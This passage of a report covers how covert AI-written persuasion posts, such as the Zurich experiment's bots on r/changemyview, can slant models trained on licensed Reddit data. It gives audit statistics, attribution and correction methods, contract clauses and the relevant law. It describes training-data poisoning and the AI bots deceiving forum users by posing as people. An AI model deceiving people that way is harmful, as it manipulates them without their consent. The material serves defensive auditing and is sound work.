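Suppose the model trained without the suspect posts takes one side in 50% of its answers and the model trained with them does so in 53%. The number of independent answers needed from each model is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

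where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 allows a 5% risk of finding a shift where none exists, and the 0.84 gives 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of that size. *evalci* (2026), a free software library for comparing language models, does this kind of calculation.

| Shift | Independent answers per model |
|---|---|
| 50% to 51% | 39,000 |
| 50% to 53% | 4,400 |
| 50% to 55% | 1,600 |
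| 50% to 60% | 390 |

Graf and colleagues used a total of 60 questions for their three brand pairs. By the same formula, that many questions would reliably detect only a shift of about 24 points or more. Asking every model the same questions makes the comparison more precise than the formula assumes, but the shift of two or three points left after post-training is still far smaller than 24.

The answers also have to be independent, and paraphrases of one question are not. A model that opposes rent control in one wording will probably oppose it in the next. If each question has m answers and the correlation between them is ρ, then n answers are worth only about

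n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ceron and colleagues collected 2,160 answers to each of 239 statements, more than half a million in all. With a correlation of 0.5, which is an assumption for illustration, they would be worth about 480 independent answers. The rewordings still make each statement's result more reliable, but they can't replace more statements.

Few auditors could write 4,400 distinct questions about rent control, but they need fewer if they compare the models question by question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) compares this to giving two students the same exam, so that neither benefits from easier questions. Averaging many answers to each question also removes most of the randomness in the models' replies. Together, the two steps can reveal differences several times smaller with the same number of questions. If the gap between the models varies by about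 10 percentage points from question to question, roughly 90 questions are enough to detect an average gap of three points.

Asking more questions does not remove the randomness of training. Two models trained on identical data can differ because they started from different random parameters or received the text in a different order. The auditor should therefore train at least two or three models on each version of the data. If models trained on the same version differ by three points, a three-point gap between two models trained on different versions is not evidence that the posts had an effect.

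Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, checks a test for drift against cases where the result is known. The test should find no difference between two sets of answers from the same model, but a clear difference after a known amount of slanted or harmful training. When the test finds no shift, the auditor should report how large a shift it could have missed. For example, a measured shift of 0.5 points with a margin of error of two points rules out a shift of three points but not one of two.

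Kaplan applied these checks to models trained on subtly harmful medical advice. Averaging seven dispositions into one score hid the change, which was concentrated in a few of them. An auditor looking for covert persuasion should likewise report results on rent control, migration and vaccines separately instead of averaging them into one political score.

Reasoning also hid the change. When a Qwen model reasoned before answering, its answers looked unaffected even after training on data that was three-quarters harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Kaplan measured dispositions, not stances, in two small models, but testing with reasoning both on and off takes little effort.

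### Tracing a shift to particular posts

If the test finds a shift, training-data attribution can help to find the posts responsible. These methods estimate how much each training text contributed to an answer. Retraining without every post in turn would be the most accurate approach, but a feed has far too many posts. One shortcut uses gradients, as in the first term of the formula from Wang and colleagues. Let s be the log-probability of an answer against rent control minus that of an answer in favour. A small training step on a post then changes s by about

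Δs ≈ −η (∇s · g),

where ∇s is the direction in which s rises fastest and g is the gradient of the loss on the post. A positive value means that training on the post moves the model against rent control.

A campaign may consist of thousands of posts that each have a tiny effect, so the developer should add up the scores for each account or group of accounts. A high total is a reason to examine those accounts, then train small models without their posts to see whether the shift disappears. A sincere landlord's posts would score the same way, so a high total is not evidence of covert persuasion.

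Searching the training text for a phrase is easier, but it can miss the cause of a preference. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that naming the outlets behind news articles substantially changed which articles models selected. The researchers counted how often the outlets' names appeared with the phrase "journalistic standards" in ten pretraining collections, but the counts were not enough to explain the models' behaviour.

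Outsiders who can't see the training data can check whether a model trained on a text by asking it to complete distinctive sentences from that text, as Waight and colleagues did. A failure is weak evidence that the model didn't train on the text. Commercial models completed at most about 10% of the state-coordinated phrases, even though such text appears in millions of documents. A model could easily have trained on the Zurich comments once and still be unable to complete any of them.

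### Correcting the model

The developer can fix the problem with the least work before the large training run, by dropping the posts responsible and repeating the small test. If the posts have already entered a large model, the amount of retraining depends on when they entered. If they entered during midtraining or post-training, the developer can repeat that stage from a saved copy of the model without repeating pretraining. If they were spread throughout pretraining, there may be no saved copy that is both clean and recent enough to be useful. Waight and colleagues cite research suggesting that it is difficult to remove the effect of particular texts after training without damaging the model.

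Supervised fine-tuning on balanced answers may be enough to correct a stance, since it removed one-sided preferences far more reliably than DPO did in experiments by Liu and colleagues. To correct a disposition, the developer could add examples of the conduct it wants, which worked better than filtering out bad examples in experiments by Tice and colleagues. Either remedy may hide a leaning on the kinds of questions used in training but leave it in place on others, so the auditor should test the corrected model with new questions, in other languages, and with reasoning on and off.

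A developer can also plan for removal before training. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, trained a seven-billion-parameter model on public web text, then trained separate modules on seven other datasets, one of which contained Reddit posts and comments. They kept the public model's parameters fixed while training each module, so the Reddit text affected only its own module and the part that controls when that module is used. An operator can remove the module without retraining anything.

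This would also make the with-and-without test take much less compute, since an auditor could ask one model the same questions with the Reddit module on and off. When Shi and colleagues removed the news module, the model became worse at writing news and changed little on unrelated tasks, but they did not measure stances. Removing a module can't undo the posts' effect if copies of them entered the public web text, or if a later stage trained the shared parameters on answers that the module had influenced.

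## What a data licence should guarantee

Several checks on a feed need records that only the platform holds, such as posting times, edit histories and reasons for removal. A buyer gets these records only if the contract requires the platform to supply them.

### What is public about existing terms

Reddit's Public Content Policy, published in May 2024, bars licensees from using deleted posts and comments and from making posts available to law enforcement, according to Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Unveils Public Content Policy as License Deals Expand* (2024). Pixel Envy's *Reddit’s Partner Policies, Applicable to ‘A.I.’ Licensees, Prohibits Using Deleted Posts* quotes a passage that also requires licensees to respect the removal of "any content we remove for violating our Content Policy".

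More of the terms came out when Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025. Licensees must connect to a "Compliance API", which automatically notifies them when users delete posts, according to PPC Land's *Reddit files lawsuit against Anthropic over unauthorized Claude AI training*. They must then stop using those posts, as National Law Review's *Beyond Copyright* (2025) explains. Both descriptions concern posts that users delete themselves. Covert AI persuasion is more likely to be removed by Reddit or a moderator than by the user who posted it, and it isn't public whether the API reports those removals too.

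Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) against Perplexity and three data-scraping companies describes the licence for its Data API, the standard route for bulk access. Reddit can revoke the licence, limits how licensees use and retain the data, and forbids AI training without a separate agreement. Google and OpenAI have such agreements, but the full details remain confidential, as eWeek's *Reddit Sues Anthropic for Scraping Forums Without Permission* noted. Reddit's stock-market filing gave the total value and length of its licensing contracts. No public document appears to show whether any of these contracts mentions AI-written posts, sets a deadline for reporting a campaign, lets the buyer audit the feed, or gives the buyer a remedy for planted text.

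The terms made public protect users and Reddit from the buyer, but they give the buyer no protection from problems with the feed's contents. Reddit nevertheless describes the product in its complaint as "authentic human discourse".

Published licence templates are little help. The Linux Foundation's Community Data License Agreement, for example, supplies data "as is", with no promise that it is accurate. Commercial sellers often promise that they have the right to supply the data, but this doesn't cover who or what wrote it. Even this promise has limits for a forum. Techdirt's *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) points out that Reddit's users keep any rights they have in their posts and Reddit holds only a licence.

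The clauses below are therefore proposals. The numbers of days and posts in them are starting points for negotiation.

### Known AI accounts and new campaigns

A disclosure clause would require the platform to list, before the first delivery and every three months afterwards, the accounts in the feed that it believes posted covert AI persuasion. The list would include accounts from networks that the platform has taken down and from experiments that researchers have reported to it. The buyer can check the list against cases it already knows about. For example, if the feed covers r/changemyview in early 2025 and the list omits the Zurich accounts, either the platform's records are faulty or it is not disclosing everything it knows.

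The contract has to define what counts as the platform's knowledge. Reddit says it had identified most of the Zurich accounts without knowing about the experiment behind them, so a clause limited to campaigns its executives knew about would not have required Reddit to report them. A better definition covers anything in the platform's moderation records, including accounts that a filter blocked without anyone learning why they existed.

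Platforms have good reasons to resist sharing a list of suspected bots. The list will wrongly accuse some people, and if it leaked, it could help operators work out what the filters detect. The buyer can accept account codes instead of names and agree to keep the list confidential. Disclosure could also spoil a running experiment that the platform has approved, so the platform might withhold the experiment's posts from the feed until the experiment ends.

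A notice clause would cover campaigns discovered after the data is delivered. The platform would have ten days from discovering a campaign to send the licensee the account codes and the identifiers of every post, including posts that nobody removed individually. It couldn't send a notice for every bad account, because Reddit removes about 100,000 a day. A threshold of ten linked accounts or 500 posts would keep the number of notices manageable and would still have covered the Zurich experiment.

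The platform might object that investigations take months and that early notice could alert the operator. A deadline that starts with a finding also gives the platform a reason to avoid making one, which is a problem for the buyer. The licence could limit this with a second deadline, requiring the platform to report a network within 60 days of blocking the tenth linked account, even if the investigation is still open. An auditor can check both deadlines against the dates in the moderation records.

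### Metadata that comes with each post

For each post, the buyer should ask for:

- a code that stays the same for all of an account's posts;
- the times of posting and of the last edit, to the minute;
- the posting route, and any "[App]" label with the date the account received it;
- whether anyone has removed the post, when, for what reason, and whether it was a moderator, an employee or a filter;
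- the vote count after the platform has taken out fake votes.

The date of the label matters because Reddit began showing the label on account profiles only on March 31, 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Without the date, a buyer can't tell whether an unlabelled older post came from an account that Reddit later recognised as automated.

A buyer can check some of these fields by comparing a few hundred posts with the live site. The site doesn't show the posting route or the reason for removal, so the buyer needs access to the platform's records to check those.

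Privacy is the platform's strongest reason for refusing to share metadata. Data Phoenix reported that Reddit's policy rules out licensing private messages, moderators' mail and non-public account details such as email and IP addresses. The platform could instead compare the addresses itself and give the buyer only a code that shows which accounts appear to belong together.

Even a group code can expose someone. If a person uses a separate account to ask about an illness, the code could show a buyer which main account is theirs. Supplying codes only for groups of ten or more accounts would avoid most of these cases. It would also miss small campaigns, but that is probably acceptable because they contribute little text.

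### Deletion lists that reach stored copies

A deletion clause would require a developer to remove every copy of a post within 30 days of receiving the post's identifier, and to pass the request to any contractor with a copy. The developer may hold the post in the raw feed, in a filtered training set and in a version rewritten by a language model. The rewritten version is the easiest to miss because a search for the original wording won't find it, so the developer needs a record that links each stored text to its source post. In Law360's *The Future Of Gen AI Training Amid Reddit Data Scraping Suit* (2025), two lawyers advise AI companies to create such a record, which they call a provenance ledger.

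Reddit users delete many posts, with or without covert persuasion. *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts* (Reagle, 2023) found that users deleted about half of all submissions in three personal-advice forums, most of them within the first day or week. A developer that receives posts in real time and doesn't process deletions will therefore keep many posts that users have withdrawn. Reagle's *Reddit, Pushshift, and deletion* reports that Pushshift, a third-party archive of Reddit data, had difficulty keeping up with deletion requests, and that some people used it to find deleted messages. A deletion list should therefore contain identifiers and no text.

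The contract must also define "removed". The Markup's *The Shadows of Removed Posts Are Hiding in Plain Sight on Reddit* (2021) described a moderator who found posts he had tried to remove still showing in his own comment history. Reddit's policy covers content that Reddit removes for violating its Content Policy, but moderators make more than half of all removals, often under their own forum's rules, such as a ban on undisclosed AI text. A clause that copies the policy's wording could therefore leave out posts that moderators removed for breaking such a ban.

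Reddit says in its complaint that it traced its data to Perplexity with the digital equivalent of "marked bills". A platform could check compliance in a similar way by inserting a few harmless test posts into the feed, listing them for deletion a month later, and asking the developer to search every stored copy for them.

The buyer is more likely than the platform to object to a deletion clause, because the buyer has to do the deleting. It also has a legitimate need to keep some records, since a buyer that erases every trace of a covert campaign can't later calculate how many tokens the campaign contributed or which models trained on it. The clause should let the buyer keep each post's identifier, length and delivery date, and a list of the training runs that used it. An auditor could keep a few copies of the text for testing, unless real users wrote it and deleted it themselves.

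### Why no platform can promise human text

No large platform could honestly warrant that people wrote everything in its feed, though a buyer might prefer that simple guarantee. A platform can observe an account, but it can't tell whether the owner typed a comment or pasted it from a chatbot. Reddit also permits AI-written text unless a forum bans it. If AI wrote 2.5% of posts, as one estimate for Reddit suggests, 250,000 posts in a feed of ten million would break the warranty.

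A platform that signed the warranty anyway would have to raise its price to cover a breach it expected, or limit its liability so much that the warranty was worthless. The buyer would also learn nothing from the warranty about how much AI text the feed contains.

The platform can honestly promise to follow stated procedures. It would describe how and how often it looks for automated and coordinated accounts, what happens to the posts it flags, and which of them stay in the feed. It would follow those procedures for the length of the contract and tell the buyer about any major change. Operators of these accounts could use a detailed description to avoid detection, so the platform might give the full version only to an auditor.

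A buyer could judge how well the procedures work from a measured error rate. The platform can run its filters offline on known covert persuasion posts mixed with posts from before 2020, and report how many of each the filters flag. This doesn't require deceiving real users. If the filters catch 80 of 100 known posts, the true detection rate is probably between 71% and 87%. The platform should test recent material as well as the Zurich comments, which came from older models and have been public for some time.

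The rate should count posts as well as accounts, since the few Zurich accounts that Reddit missed wrote most of the visible comments.

### The acceptance test

Before accepting a delivery, the buyer can check a random sample. Suppose a share p of the posts is covert AI persuasion, the buyer checks n posts, and the check recognises a share s of the covert ones. The chance of finding none is

(1 − sp)ⁿ.

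To have 95% confidence that p is below some limit, the buyer sets this chance to 0.05 and solves for p. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is roughly

p ≈ 3 / (s × n).

If a check of 3,000 posts finds no covert posts, the upper limit on their share of the feed is 0.1%, assuming the check never misses one. If the check finds only 80% of them, the limit rises to 0.125%, or up to 12,500 covert posts in a feed of ten million.

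A reviewer has to read the account's other posts too, so checking 3,000 posts at ten minutes each takes 500 hours. The buyer can save most of that time by running an AI-text detector first and reviewing only the posts it flags, but the two detection rates then multiply. If the detector flags 80% of covert posts and the reviewers recognise 80% of those, s is 0.64 and the limit becomes 0.16%.

The contract should define what counts as a hit. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% would flag about 30 posts in a sample of 3,000 written entirely by people, so a flag alone can't justify rejecting the feed. A hit should require evidence of both AI writing and deception, such as contradictory biographies, and the platform should be able to respond with its account records.

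A rule that allows no hits will also reject many good feeds. The table shows some alternatives for a buyer who wants 95% confidence that covert persuasion makes up less than 0.1% of posts, and whose check finds 80% of cases. The last column gives the chance that the buyer would accept a much cleaner feed, with a true share of 0.02%.

| Hits permitted | Posts to check | Chance that the cleaner feed passes |
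|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,750 | 55% |
| 1 | 5,930 | 75% |
| 2 | 7,870 | 87% |
| 3 | 9,690 | 93% |

If the test allowed no hits, the platform would fail almost half the time, even with a feed five times cleaner than the contract required. It could reasonably insist on a larger sample.

Where the sample comes from matters even more than its size. At the 2023 rate, Reddit users wrote roughly 900 million comments during the four months of the Zurich experiment. A random sample of 3,000 would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of the experiment's comments. But the bots wrote about 0.14% to 0.21% of posts in r/changemyview, so a sample of 3,000 from that forum would have contained four to six of them on average. A check that recognised 80% of the bots' posts would have missed every one in the sample 1% to 3% of the time. A check that recognised 20%, which may be more realistic for posts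 that no reader reported as AI-written, would have missed every one 28% to 42% of the time.

The buyer should therefore run separate tests on the forums where people argue about politics, health or products, and on any forum it plans to use in post-training. It should also choose the posts itself, at random, because a sample the platform selects proves little about the rest.

### Audits and a ceiling on AI text

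The acceptance test covers one delivery, but a feed continues for years. An audit clause would let the buyer repeat the test every three months and have an independent auditor inspect the platform's moderation records. The auditor could see network addresses and device data under a duty of confidentiality, then report only totals and account codes. The platform might refuse because giving an auditor access would disclose private data, or because the buyer is a competitor. Google, for example, buys Reddit's posts and competes with it for visitors. Letting the platform veto particular auditors would partly address the concern about competition.

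A buyer may also want a ceiling on all undisclosed AI text, whether or not it is meant to persuade. A test that requires zero hits is useless for this, because a typical sample of 3,000 Reddit posts probably contains dozens written by AI. The buyer has to estimate the share of AI text and correct for the detector's errors. If a detector flags 80% of AI text and 1% of human text, 101 flags in 3,000 posts give an estimate of 3.0%. The upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3.7%, if those two rates are exactly right. The feed would pass a ceiling of 4% but not one of 3.5%.

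The parties need to name the detector, its version and its cut-off, because an update could change the result even if the posts stay the same. They should also remeasure its false positive rate on old posts from the same forums.

Of all the clauses, a platform has the best reason to refuse a ceiling on the share of AI-written text. Reddit doesn't control whether its users draft comments with a chatbot, and many who do are translating their own opinions. A strict ceiling would give Reddit an incentive to drive those people away or remove their posts from the feed. It would also do little against covert persuasion, which may be a tiny part of the AI text. Lowering the price when the share exceeds the ceiling makes more sense than treating the excess as a breach.

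### Remedies once a model is trained

Deleting stored copies of a post doesn't remove its effect from a model that has already trained on it. Pixel Envy doubted that developers would retrain their models every time users deleted posts. A duty to "cease ongoing use" leaves open whether running the finished model counts as use, so the contract should specify whether it does.

In its suit against Anthropic, Reddit alleges that the company took data without a licence and asks for the deletion of all AI models and datasets that contain Reddit content, according to The Decoder's *Reddit sues Anthropic for scraping site content to train Claude*. That remedy would be out of proportion for a licensee that unknowingly received a few thousand covert comments. Law360's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) reported in March 2026 that a federal judge had sent the case back to state court, finding that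 federal law doesn't displace Reddit's claims. The ruling suggests that contract duties about training data can be enforced separately from copyright, though it doesn't decide whether Anthropic broke any.

A refund in proportion to the planted posts would be too small to compensate the buyer or give Reddit a reason to look for bots. Dividing the reported price of Google's deal by the number of comments posted in 2023 gives about two cents per comment, so a refund for every comment planted in the Zurich experiment would be about $39.

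It would be more useful for the platform to pay for a test of whether the posts did any harm. Training three versions of a 1.3-billion-parameter model three times each would cost about $8,000, assuming four nodes of eight chips, nine hours a run and $3 per chip-hour. If the test shows no shift in the model's values, the developer need only leave the posts out of future training. If it shows one, the developer can repeat the affected midtraining or post-training stage, and the parties can share the cost up to a fixed limit. The platform will want a low limit because it has no control over how the developer uses the feed. The developer should tell the platform which stages will use the posts before they agree on the limit.

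According to National Law Review, a 2021 paper by Anthropic researchers listed r/changemyview among good sources of examples for fine-tuning. A few hundred bot comments could matter much more in fine-tuning than in pretraining.

The limit should not protect the platform if it knew about a campaign and did not report it. Otherwise, staying silent could cost the platform less than reporting the campaign.

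### Applying the clauses to the Zurich comments

Google and OpenAI both had contracts with Reddit during the experiment. The table assumes those contracts had contained the clauses above, with 10 days for notice and another 30 for deletion.

| Date | What happened | What the clauses would have required |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 to March 2025 | The bots posted, and Reddit shadow-banned 21 of the 34 accounts within two weeks | Reddit reports the 21 accounts and its reasons; if it linked ten or more of them, the 60-day limit starts |
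| March 17, 2025 | The researchers wrote to the moderators | The moderators tell Reddit, and the ten days start |
| March 27 | – | Reddit sends Google and OpenAI all 34 account codes and every comment's identifier |
| April 26 | The moderators told the forum | Google and OpenAI confirm that they have deleted every stored copy |

One weakness of the second row is that the contract can't oblige moderators to tell Reddit anything, because they are volunteers and not parties to the licence. Reddit could add the duty to its own rules for moderators, or agree with the buyer that a message to a forum's moderators counts as a message to Reddit. Without either change, the ten days might have started only on April 26. Google and OpenAI would then have heard by May 6 and finished deleting by June 5, and any training run that began in the extra 40 days could have included the comments.

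The university had no contract with the AI developers either. Reddit could require researchers to report experiments on its site directly to the company, which would be faster than relying on moderators. But people who ignore Reddit's existing rules might ignore this one too.

The early report on the 21 accounts might have helped most. Reddit may not have known what the accounts were for. But a developer that saw a cluster of blocked accounts in one debating forum could have looked for others that behaved the same way, such as by regularly replying about 15 minutes after a new post. The developer could also have held back recent posts from that forum until it had an explanation.

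If Reddit treated the comments as violations of its Content Policy, the terms that are public probably required Google and OpenAI to stop using them once Reddit removed them. That duty is of little use unless Reddit also told the companies which comments it had removed.

### What the law requires

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate text to mark the output in a machine-readable form. Systems that came onto the market on or after August 2, 2026 had to comply from that date, and older ones had until December 2, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). The extra four months come from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that the EU published on July 24, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It entered into force three days later. The European Commission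 has issued guidelines, and there is a voluntary code of practice on marking, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

The marks that Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires on AI-generated text may help a buyer find AI posts by careless operators, but an operator can avoid or remove them. Marks stored in a file's metadata disappear when someone pastes the text into a comment box. The duty to mark text also falls on the companies that provide the AI systems, not on the platform where it is posted. A licence could therefore require the platform to preserve any marks that survive posting and to tell the buyer about those it finds.

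Under Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act, anyone who uses AI to publish text that informs the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. There is an exception for text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. It is unclear whether a comment in a debating forum counts as informing the public. The Zurich researchers reviewed their comments, so a similar team might claim the exception today, although it is hard to see how an operator posing as a trauma counsellor would be taking editorial responsibility.

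The Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. Under its original timetable, this duty began in August 2025 for new models and begins in August 2027 for those already on the market. The summary is meant to be comprehensive but not technically detailed, for example by listing the main collections of data, so it wouldn't show whether one forum's posts included a covert persuasion campaign.

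California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to develop any generative AI system released since 2022 and available to Californians. *Civil Code section 3111* lists 12 topics for the summary, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and when the data was collected. The developer must also describe any cleaning of the data and its purpose, which seems to include any filter against covert persuasion. The legislature re-enacted the section in 2025 while tidying the state's codes, and AGORA's version, *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, has the same 12 topics.

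One of the 12 required disclosures is whether development used "synthetic data generation". *California Code, Civil Code* defines the term as using seed data to create artificial data with similar statistical characteristics. A developer that has a language model rewrite a feed before training may well have done this, but one that unknowingly buys a bot's comment in the feed hasn't. A company could therefore have to disclose its own rewriting of human posts but have nothing to disclose about AI posts that it believed were human.

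xAI challenged the law in court in December 2025, arguing that California was compelling it to speak and to reveal trade secrets, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues because xAI had not shown it was likely to win, as Insurance Journal reported in *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026). An appeals court heard arguments on November 18 and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). The duty remains in force in the meantime. AB 2013 has no penalties of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its general law on unfair competition.

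The disclosures published so far are broad. Popular AI reports that OpenAI's disclosure groups its data into categories such as public material, data from partnerships and synthetic data. An outsider can learn from this that OpenAI licenses data, but not which forums the data came from or which months it covers.

Both laws place their disclosure duties on companies that build or use AI systems. A platform that only sells posts therefore has no duty under them to report a campaign, supply metadata or correct a delivery, so the buyer has to require all three in the contract.

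### Whether the clauses are worth their price

A platform can argue that its ordinary safeguards are enough. Users vote bad comments down, moderators remove rule-breakers, and the company has a commercial incentive to keep bots out. In a February call with investors (Reddit, 2026), Huffman warned that users lose trust when they can't easily tell a person's opinion from a bot's. Reddit relies on that trust to sell its advertising and data.

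Votes are a poor safeguard against covert AI persuasion. The Zurich bots won approval far more often than human commenters did, and anyone can buy upvotes. Moderation did better, blocking most of the bots' accounts, but a data buyer won't know which accounts were blocked unless the platform shares that information.

Buyers also have reasons to take data as is. It is cheaper, and a large developer filters everything it trains on anyway. The amount of covert persuasion may also be too small to do harm, since the Zurich comments would have made up a far smaller share of a large pretraining run than any that researchers have tested for a change in a model's stance. A developer that uses a feed only for pretraining could reasonably decide that the risk doesn't justify the cost of audits and warranties.

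A developer licensing data from a platform should ask for notice of covert persuasion campaigns and for working deletion lists. Providing these would take the platform little extra work, because it already finds campaigns and runs a service that reports deletions. The developer's own filters can't replace them, because the developer never sees the platform's device and network records.

The case for the other clauses depends on how the buyer will use the posts. A developer that turns highly rated replies from a debating forum into example answers takes a much greater risk than one that only pretrains on them. The first developer has good reason to pay for metadata, separate acceptance tests and a share of the cost of repeating a training stage. It may also need only a few forums, which makes the tests cheaper and leaves the platform with far fewer users' records to protect.
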